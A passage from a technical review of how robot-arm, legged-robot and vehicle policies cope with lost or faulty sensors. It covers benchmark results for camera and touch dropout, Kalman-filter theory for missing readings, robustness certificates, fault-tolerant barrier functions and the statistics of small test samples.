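Jiang and colleagues compared several versions of GR00T N1.5 to find out which parts mattered. GR00T N1.5 is an older release than the one Suh and colleagues used. The first column shows the ordinary success rate, and the others show retention.

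| Version | All cameras | Wrist lost at 30% | Third-person lost at 30% | All lost at 30% | Wrist lost at 60% | Third-person lost at 60% | All lost at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| More ordinary training, with estimates | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Training with missing views, no estimates | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
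| MINT (both) | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.37 |

Training with missing views helped more than the estimates did. The estimates helped most when the third-person cameras failed early, and made little difference in most other conditions. They also require much more computation, since each world-model prediction takes about 100 trillion calculations, compared with 2.5 trillion for one GR00T query.

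Jiang and colleagues suggest that practice with missing views also improves performance when every camera works, perhaps by reducing over-reliance. Their control experiment doesn't support this, because additional ordinary training raised success almost as much, to 0.53.

The results for π0.5 were weaker. MINT raised retention from 0.34 to 0.50 when the third-person camera was lost early, but it showed no benefit when the wrist camera was lost early. In that condition, retention was 0.16 with MINT and 0.17 for the original model. The original model's average includes zeros for three tasks that it never solved even with all cameras. On the other 15 tasks, retention was 0.15 with MINT and 0.20 for the original.

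On a real AgiBot G2 robot, Jiang and colleagues compared GR00T with and without MINT on four tasks, running ten trials per task in each condition. GR00T did better with MINT in every condition with missing cameras, and no worse when all cameras worked.

### Comparing the two sets of results

Jiang and colleagues and Suh and colleagues both found that losing the wrist camera is usually worse than losing the scene view, and that an early loss is usually worse than a late one. Both also found that training with missing images helps more than changing the inputs of an ordinary policy.

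MAIL-Bench shows how much the first result depends on the task. In scenes the original π0.5 had solved, it still closed the fridge 70% of the time when it lost its wrist camera at 30%, but it never turned on the tap. When it lost its third-person cameras instead, it closed the fridge only 9% of the time but always turned on the tap.

MAIL-Bench doesn't measure contact or force, so it can't show whether MINT makes a robot safer. For example, GR00T with MINT opened the head of a stand mixer in every scene it had previously solved, even with all cameras off from 60% of the way through, but the score would be the same whether it lifted the head gently or hard.

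MAIL-Bench's official score covers only lasting losses. MINT was also trained on intermittent losses, but Jiang and colleagues report no separate results for them. *LIBERO-VPro* offers some evidence on short faults. π0.5 succeeded in 82.8% of runs with brief blackouts or bursts of noise, compared with 22.7% when one view was missing throughout. Faults had less effect during the grasp than during reaching, carrying or the moments before placing.

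### Losing touch

A dead touch sensor that reads zero gives the same reading as a working sensor that is touching nothing. In *CoTacWAM*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) therefore give their model an availability mask with separate entries for the left touch pad, the right touch pad and the wrist camera. In training, they remove whole streams and single pads.

They tested this model and three others with touch sensors on a real arm, removing either touch or the wrist camera for the whole run. The table shows success rates from 20 trials per condition.

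| Model | Wiping, all sensors | Wiping, no touch | Wiping, no wrist camera | Tofu, all sensors | Tofu, no touch | Tofu, no wrist camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTP-1 | 45% | 30% | 0% | 45% | 35% | 0% |
| N0-VTLA | 15% | 10% | 0% | 65% | 30% | 0% |
| N0-TWAM | 55% | 30% | 0% | 30% | 25% | 0% |
| CoTacWAM | 80% | 60% | 70% | 85% | 55% | 75% |

Losing touch input lowered success in every row, though some differences are only a single trial. The other three models failed completely without the wrist camera, so touch sensors did not make them robust to losing sight of the object. Jin and colleagues describe training only their own model with sensor streams removed, which may explain much of its advantage.

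Touch also affects how a robot responds to failure. In *Visible Touch* (2026), a policy with touch readings tried again after failing to grasp a transparent tube. Without them, it did not try again, probably because the missed grasp was hard to see. *On the Importance of Tactile Sensing for Imitation Learning* (2025) reports that adding touch to vision cut failures at lighting a match by over 40%, partly because the robot less often pressed too hard or too lightly. The policies without touch had also trained without it, so the result measures the benefit of adding touch, and losing touch suddenly could affect performance more.

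A camera can partly replace a touch sensor. In *FELT*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) trained a network to generate touch readings from wrist-camera images. Policies that used the generated readings did better than vision-only policies on all four real-robot tasks. But this method fails if the wrist camera does, and it can't detect a force that leaves no visible sign.

### A test protocol for manipulation

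These results suggest varying at least five things when testing a robot arm.

| What to vary | Settings | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Scene, wrist, both | Models differ in which one they depend on |
| Fault | Flagged loss, blackout, freeze, short delay | Good results on one don't carry over reliably to another |
| Onset | Start, reaching, just after the grasp, carrying | The most harmful fault changes during the task |
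| Duration | One chunk, a few seconds, the rest of the task | Policies can ride out brief faults and still fail under lasting ones |
| Layout | Familiar and new object positions | A memorised layout can hide the loss of a camera |

The first four rows give 3 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 144 combinations. At 20 runs each, every layout needs 2,880 runs, which is practical in simulation but would take 96 hours on a real robot at two minutes per run. Engineers can run the full set in simulation and repeat the most harmful combinations on the robot. They should also repeat a few that looked harmless, since tests on a real car found that some faults ranked as mild using recorded data were dangerous.

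Each run should start from the same scene as a fault-free run, as in MAIL-Bench, and record more than success:

- contact with anything other than the target, and how far other objects moved
- the highest contact force and how long it lasted, sampled quickly enough to catch short peaks, which the 20 samples per second in Suh and colleagues' simulations could miss
- drops, along with the number of runs in which the robot had grasped something it could drop
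- joint speeds and the distance to joint limits.

Failed runs usually last longer than successful ones, so engineers should also compare harm over the same length of time after the fault.

The tests should also include a simple alternative policy that holds the arm still and leaves the gripper as it is once the software detects a fault. When the wrist camera was frozen from the start, π0.5 completed none of the Spatial tasks and pressed hard on something in 36% of runs, so stopping would almost certainly have been better. When the wrist camera went black after the gripper had closed, π0.5 completed 77.3% of the tasks and dropped the object in 4.0%. Continuing may be worthwhile in that case, depending on what the robot is carrying and who is nearby.

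## What tests and proofs can establish

Tests on cars and robot arms cover only the faults that engineers choose to try. A proof can cover untested faults, but only if the machine and its faults meet the proof's assumptions. Much of the theory of missing data concerns how long a controller can work without readings.

### How errors grow without readings

Suppose a balancing robot's controller estimates how far the robot is leaning. If the robot leans slightly more than the estimate, it also tips slightly faster than expected. Without new readings, the error therefore grows by some factor a at each step. If random disturbances add a variance of 1 per step, each missed reading gives

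new variance = a² × old variance + 1

With a = 1.2, the old variance is multiplied by 1.44 each time. The table starts from a variance of 1 and compares this robot with two machines whose errors don't grow by themselves.

| Readings missed in a row | Variance, a = 0.8 | Variance, a = 1 | Variance, a = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 6 | 18 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 11 | 123 |
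| 20 | 2.8 | 21 | 4,808 |

*Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues, 2004) works out how many readings a Kalman filter needs. This filter updates its belief exactly for linear systems with Gaussian noise. In the paper's model, each reading arrives with probability p, independently of the others, and missing readings are marked as missing in the filter's input.

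The chance of missing k readings in a row is (1 − p)^k, and the variance after k misses grows roughly like a^(2k). The expected variance adds up the products of the two, and this sum is finite only if (1 − p) × a² is less than 1. The arrival rate must therefore satisfy

p > 1 − 1/a²

For a = 1.2, the critical rate is about 0.31. If several quantities are estimated together, using the largest growth factor in this formula gives a lower bound on the critical rate.

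An arrival rate above the critical value doesn't make the robot safe. The next table assumes that every reading that arrives resets the variance to 1.

| Share of readings that arrive | Expected variance | Chance that the last five readings are all missing |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2 | 0.001% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.1% |
| 35% | 15.6 | 11.6% |
| 31% | 156 | 15.6% |
| 30% | Infinite | 16.8% |

As the arrival rate falls from 31% to 30%, the expected variance becomes infinite, but the chance of five missing readings barely changes. The variance becomes infinite because of very long gaps, which are so rare that a robot might never experience one. The critical rate also depends on how error is measured. *Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations* (2009) proves that the expected squared error and the expected size of the error have different critical rates. Replacing a² with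 a in the sum above gives a critical rate of about 17% for the expected size of the error.

In *Kalman Filtering Over a Packet-Dropping Network*, Shi, Epstein and Murray (2010) instead asked how likely the variance is to stay below a chosen limit. That probability is more useful for a robot that falls once its error gets too big. If a variance of 18 is enough to make the robot fall, an arrival rate of 50% is far too low, even though it is well above the critical rate.

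### The same loss rate can mean very different faults

Suppose a sensor sends ten readings a second and loses 10% of them over 100 seconds. If it loses every tenth reading, the balancing robot's variance never goes above 2.4. If it loses the same number in a single 10-second outage, the typical error in theory grows to about 150 million times its starting size, though a real robot would have fallen in the first few seconds of the outage. A car at 50 km/h would travel 2.8 m between the readings before and after a single lost reading, and about 140 m between those before and after the 10-second outage.

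A later paper with the same main title, *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2012), extended the analysis to losses that come in bursts. For the balancing robot, the critical quantity is then the chance r that a failed sensor recovers at each step. An outage lasts at least k more steps with probability (1 − r)^k, so the expected variance is finite only if r is above 0.31, meaning the average outage is shorter than 3.3 steps.

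A sensor might fail on only one step in a million but take ten steps to recover on average. It would then work 99.999% of the time. But if each outage has a 0.9 chance of lasting another step, and the variance grows by a factor of 1.44 on each step without a reading, the expected variance is infinite because 0.9 × 1.44 is greater than 1. Engineers should therefore report how long outages last as well as how often readings go missing.

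### Learning with missing observations

The Kalman filter needs a known model of the machine. Chen, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability*, studied how quickly a policy can learn when the model has to be learned from incomplete observations. Their proofs cover problems with finite numbers of states and actions, in which observations go missing independently and each loss is reported to the policy.

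They measured regret, which is how much less total reward the policy earns during training than the best policy with the same missing observations. Their bounds on regret grow with the square root of the number of training episodes, so the bound on the average shortfall per episode halves when the policy trains four times as long.

Missing observations slow learning because learning what an action did requires seeing two consecutive states. If each state is visible half the time, only a quarter of the steps show both. When observations are lost rarely enough, the regret eventually grows no faster with the number of states and actions than it does with full observation. With five actions, this result requires more than 80% of observations to arrive. The bound grows faster with episode length than the best bound with full observation does. Ignoring constants, its main term is about 300 times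 as large for ten-step episodes.

A policy with low regret may still perform badly without its sensors, since even the best policy with missing observations may do so. Chen and colleagues show how suddenly performance can drop in an example with delayed observations. The policy can earn a reward at only one moment, by choosing the action that matches the state. With a delay of d steps, the state arrives just in time and the policy loses no reward, but with one more step of delay, the policy has to guess and is wrong half the time.

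Computing the best policy can also be impractical. During a gap, the policy has to account for the last state it observed and every action since. With five possible actions and ten steps without an observation, there are almost 10 million action sequences for each last observed state. Chen and colleagues tested their method only on delays, so their results for missing observations are theoretical.

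### *When Sensors Fail*: a bound on lost reward

Vogt-Lowell, Tsiligkaridis and colleagues (2026), in *When Sensors Fail*, combined a theoretical bound with experiments on simulated robots. Their fault model has two layers. Each sensor switches between working and failed with fixed probabilities, and so does each group of sensors, which might share a power line or a data cable. A sensor's readings reach the policy only if both the sensor and its group are working. The share of time a sensor is available is

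[recover / (fail + recover)] for the sensor × [recover / (fail + recover)] for its group

The software replaces lost readings with zeros. The researchers proved that, on average,

lost reward ≤ (L_Q × L_π) / (1 − γ) × Σ (share of time sensor is down × average size of its reading)

The sum runs over the sensors. L_π limits how much the action can change when a reading changes, so a smooth policy has a small L_π. L_Q limits how much future reward can change when the action changes. The discount factor γ is the weight of a reward one step later relative to a reward now.

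Suppose L_Q is 2, L_π is 0.5 and γ is 0.99. If one sensor has readings of average size 1 and is down 10% of the time, the bound on lost reward is 2 × 0.5 × 100 × 0.1 = 10. If the reward is at most 1 per step, the total discounted reward is at most 100, so a bound of 10 is informative. With ten such sensors, the bound is 100, which doesn't rule out losing all the reward.

Smoothness alone is not a sensible goal, because a policy that ignores every sensor has an L_π of zero and loses nothing when they fail, but may be useless. Like retention, the bound has to be read alongside the score with all sensors working.

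How long faults last doesn't affect this average if the share of downtime stays the same. It affects how far a single run can exceed the average. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess is no more than

C × the smaller of [√(2τ × ln(2/δ) / (1 − γ²)) + (4/3) × τ × ln(2/δ)] and [1 / (1 − γ)]

Here C is an upper limit on the loss from one step. The mixing time τ is roughly the number of steps until the robot's state and its faults no longer depend on how they started, and longer outages increase it. With γ = 0.99 and 95% confidence, the excess is at most 24C for τ = 1 and 58C for τ = 4. Once τ reaches about 9, which is less than half a second at 20 steps per second, the bound reaches its cap of 100C. That is also the total loss if every step is as bad as possible, so the theorem then adds nothing useful.

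The proof also assumes that faults are independent of the robot's state. This excludes cases where low sun blinds a camera in difficult scenes, and the assumption is hard to satisfy even when a loose cable causes the fault. A robot that has been without its camera for three seconds has probably drifted into unusual states. Its state is then related to the continuing fault because the fault has affected its actions. The assumption is therefore least realistic for lasting faults.

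### How persistent were the simulated faults?

Vogt-Lowell and colleagues tested policies on four bodies in the MuJoCo physics simulator: HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant. They compared a memoryless network with six sequence models, including recurrent networks, state-space models and transformers. They trained each by reinforcement learning for a million steps, once with all sensor readings and once with faults. The policies received an availability mask that flagged the faults.

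Every policy earned less reward with faults. The memoryless network lost the most on average, especially on Hopper and Walker2d. An ordinary transformer had the highest median reward on all four bodies, while the recurrent and state-space models rarely did much better than the memoryless network. With all readings available, the memoryless network often did best.

The researchers chose settings that make the faults very short, although they describe the faults as "temporally persistent". At each step, a working group failed with probability 55% and a failed group recovered with probability 90%. A sensor was available about 61% of the time, counting its own failures as well as its group's, but a group's outages lasted only 1.1 steps on average. Independent losses at the same overall rate would have lasted longer, about 1.6 steps.

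A transformer therefore usually had a reading from one or two steps earlier. The experiment is good evidence that using recent readings helps with frequent short gaps, but it provides little evidence about a sensor that stays dead. The theorem does not explain the transformer's advantage, because it covers only policies that act on the current readings. The ranking of the memory designs may also depend on tuning, since all the models used the same reinforcement learning settings.

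### What certificates for several sensors cover

A robustness certificate is a proof that a network's output stays the same, or within stated limits, for every input change of a certain kind and size. Most certificates cover small changes. Losing a camera changes every pixel in its image, so the change is usually far outside the certified range.

*MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) certifies networks that combine two streams. The certificates cover attacks that change a limited number of elements in each stream, such as pixels or video frames. The method draws many small random samples from both streams, runs the network on each sample and takes a vote. If an attacker changes only a few elements, most samples contain none of the changed ones.

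Let q be the chance that a sample contains no changed elements. Ignoring small rounding terms, the vote can't change if

share of votes for the winner − share for the runner-up ≥ 2 × (1 − q)

In a test on recognising emotions, each input had 108 video frames and 79,380 audio frames, and each sample drew 5 of the video frames and 1,000 of the audio frames. If an attacker changes 8 frames of each kind, the probability q that a sample contains no changed frames is about 0.61, so the winning label must lead by 0.78. The method certified more than 40% of test inputs against 8 changed frames of each kind, and none against 10.

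If an entire stream changes, every sample contains changed elements, so q is 0 and the winner would need a lead of 2. But vote shares can't differ by more than 1, so the certificate can't cover a blackout, even if the network handles one well.

*COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) certifies detection of the car in front when that car turns by up to 30° or its distance varies between 10 and 15 m. The method divides each range into small intervals, adds random noise to the camera and lidar data 1,000 times per interval, and uses the median output. The certificates hold with 95% confidence. The table shows the share of 62 simulated scenes in each test for which the method guaranteed detection or an accurate bounding box.

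| Detector | Sensors | Detected, car turned | Accurate box, car turned | Detected, distance changed | Accurate box, distance changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 75.8% | 0% | 27.4% | 0% |
| SECOND | Lidar | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs | Both | 50.0% | 53.2% | 61.3% | 48.4% |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A zero means that the method couldn't prove robustness, but the detector may still be accurate. For example, the noise-smoothed SECOND still produced accurate boxes in 54.8% of scenes when the researchers searched for the worst angle up to 30°. In all these tests both sensors worked and the changes were in the scene itself, so the certificates don't apply to a missing, frozen or misaligned sensor stream.

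*Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (Moayedikia, 2026) presents a method that covers missing streams. The method outputs a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It uses separate calibration data for each combination of available streams to decide how large the sets must be, and the guarantee holds for each combination.

This guarantee requires a correct availability mask, so it doesn't cover silent faults. The calibration examples must also resemble the cases in which streams go missing in use. If engineers remove a camera at random for calibration but the camera fails mainly in low sun, the 90% guarantee no longer applies. A guaranteed set can also be uninformative. If "clear road" and "obstacle" are the only possibilities, a set containing both is certain to include the right answer, but the car would still have to slow down.

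### From one prediction to a whole run

A guarantee for each prediction gives less assurance about a whole drive. If each prediction set has a 10% chance of missing the right label, a car that makes 1,000 predictions will have about 100 misses on average. To ensure a 95% chance of no misses during the drive, without assuming that misses are independent, the miss rate for each prediction would have to be at most 0.005%.

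Limiting the error in each action doesn't limit how far the machine drifts either. Suppose a lost stream adds an error of at most 1 cm at each step, and the machine multiplies its existing error by a. The total error can then reach

1 + a + a² + … + a^(n − 1) cm after n steps

Both machines meet the same limit on each action. The one with a = 0.8 never strays more than 5 cm from its path, but the one with a = 1.2 can be 26 cm away after 10 steps and 187 cm away after 20.

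The number of possible fault histories also grows quickly with the number of time steps. If at least one of three sensors works at each step, there are 7 possible patterns per step and 7¹⁰, or about 282 million, histories over ten steps. If a failed sensor also never recovers, only 331 of these histories remain. When that assumption is justified, a proof or test can cover a much larger share of the possible histories.

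Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Fault Tolerant Neural Control Barrier Functions for Robotic Systems under Sensor Faults*, came closest to a guarantee for an entire run. They use a control barrier function, which is positive inside a safe region and zero at its edge. Near the edge, the controller chooses actions that push the machine back inside. The controller has a list of possible fault patterns, each naming the sensors that might be faulty, but isn't told which pattern has occurred. It works as follows:

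1. For each pattern on the list, a filter estimates the machine's state without using the suspect sensors.
2. The controller looks for an action that is safe according to every filter.
3. If there is no such action, the controller compares filters that disagree with another filter that leaves out both sets of suspect sensors. It discards the estimate that doesn't match.

The proof lets the faulty sensors send any values, so it covers silent faults, including frozen readings. If its conditions hold, the machine stays in the safe region for the whole run with at least a chosen probability.

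Those conditions are demanding, since the engineer must know the machine's dynamics and list the possible fault patterns. A safe action must exist whenever the remaining estimates agree closely enough. After removing the sensors affected by any two fault patterns, the rest must still be enough to track the state. If the engineer of a car lists camera failure and lidar failure as separate patterns, the car needs enough other sensors to track its state without either. The proof also assumes that readings are linear functions of the state plus noise, which camera images aren't. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the method on a mobile robot avoiding obstacles and on one spacecraft approaching another, both much simpler to model than a robot arm in a kitchen.

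### What a few successful runs show

Without a proof, engineers have to estimate the failure rate from tests. If a robot fails with probability f in each independent run, it succeeds n times in a row with probability (1 − f)^n. The highest failure rate that still gives at least a 5% chance of this result is

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the one-sided 95% upper limit for a test with no failures.

| Successful runs, no failures | Failure rate could be as high as |
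|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For larger tests, the limit is close to 3 divided by the number of runs. The formula is a special case of the Clopper–Pearson method, which Wang and colleagues used to bound the vote shares in their certificates.

Several real-robot results look less certain when judged this way. The retrained camera network that completed all 12 drives with mud, glare and rain could still fail on up to 22% of such drives. Cassie made only two walking or turning runs with each combination of lost leg sensors, so each result is compatible with a chance of falling as high as 78%. Pooling all 24 runs with lost sensors lowers the limit to 12%, but only if every combination is equally risky.

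Comparisons between small samples are also weak. The real WidowX arm succeeded in 9 of 10 trials when its scene camera's image was black and in 5 of 10 when the image was frozen. If the two faults were equally harmful, a difference at least this large would occur about 14% of the time. The much larger simulated tests are better evidence that freezes do more damage.

These limits apply only to the conditions tested. Three thousand runs with the same cup in the same place provide very little evidence about a different cup, and a thousand randomly timed blackouts provide little about a freeze.

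### Shared causes limit redundancy

Backup sensors seem to offer a way around the problem of testing for rare failures. Suppose a camera and a radar each fail on 1 trip in 10,000. If their failures are independent, both fail on 1 trip in 100 million. But suppose 5% of each sensor's failures come from a shared cause, such as a power supply, that disables both. The chance of losing both is then

0.05 × 0.0001 + (0.95 × 0.0001)² ≈ 0.000005

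That is 5 trips in a million, about 500 times as many as there would be if the sensors failed independently. Almost all of them come from the shared cause, so making the independent failures ten times rarer would barely change the result. Adding a third sensor on the same power supply wouldn't help either, but moving one sensor to a separate supply would.

Test drives can't easily reveal the shared cause. To show with 95% confidence that both sensors fail on fewer than 5 trips in a million, engineers would need about 600,000 trips without a joint failure. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100 million, they would need about 300 million such trips. Before relying on a backup sensor, engineers should trace its power, cables, computer and software to find what it shares with the main one, then disable each shared part in a test.
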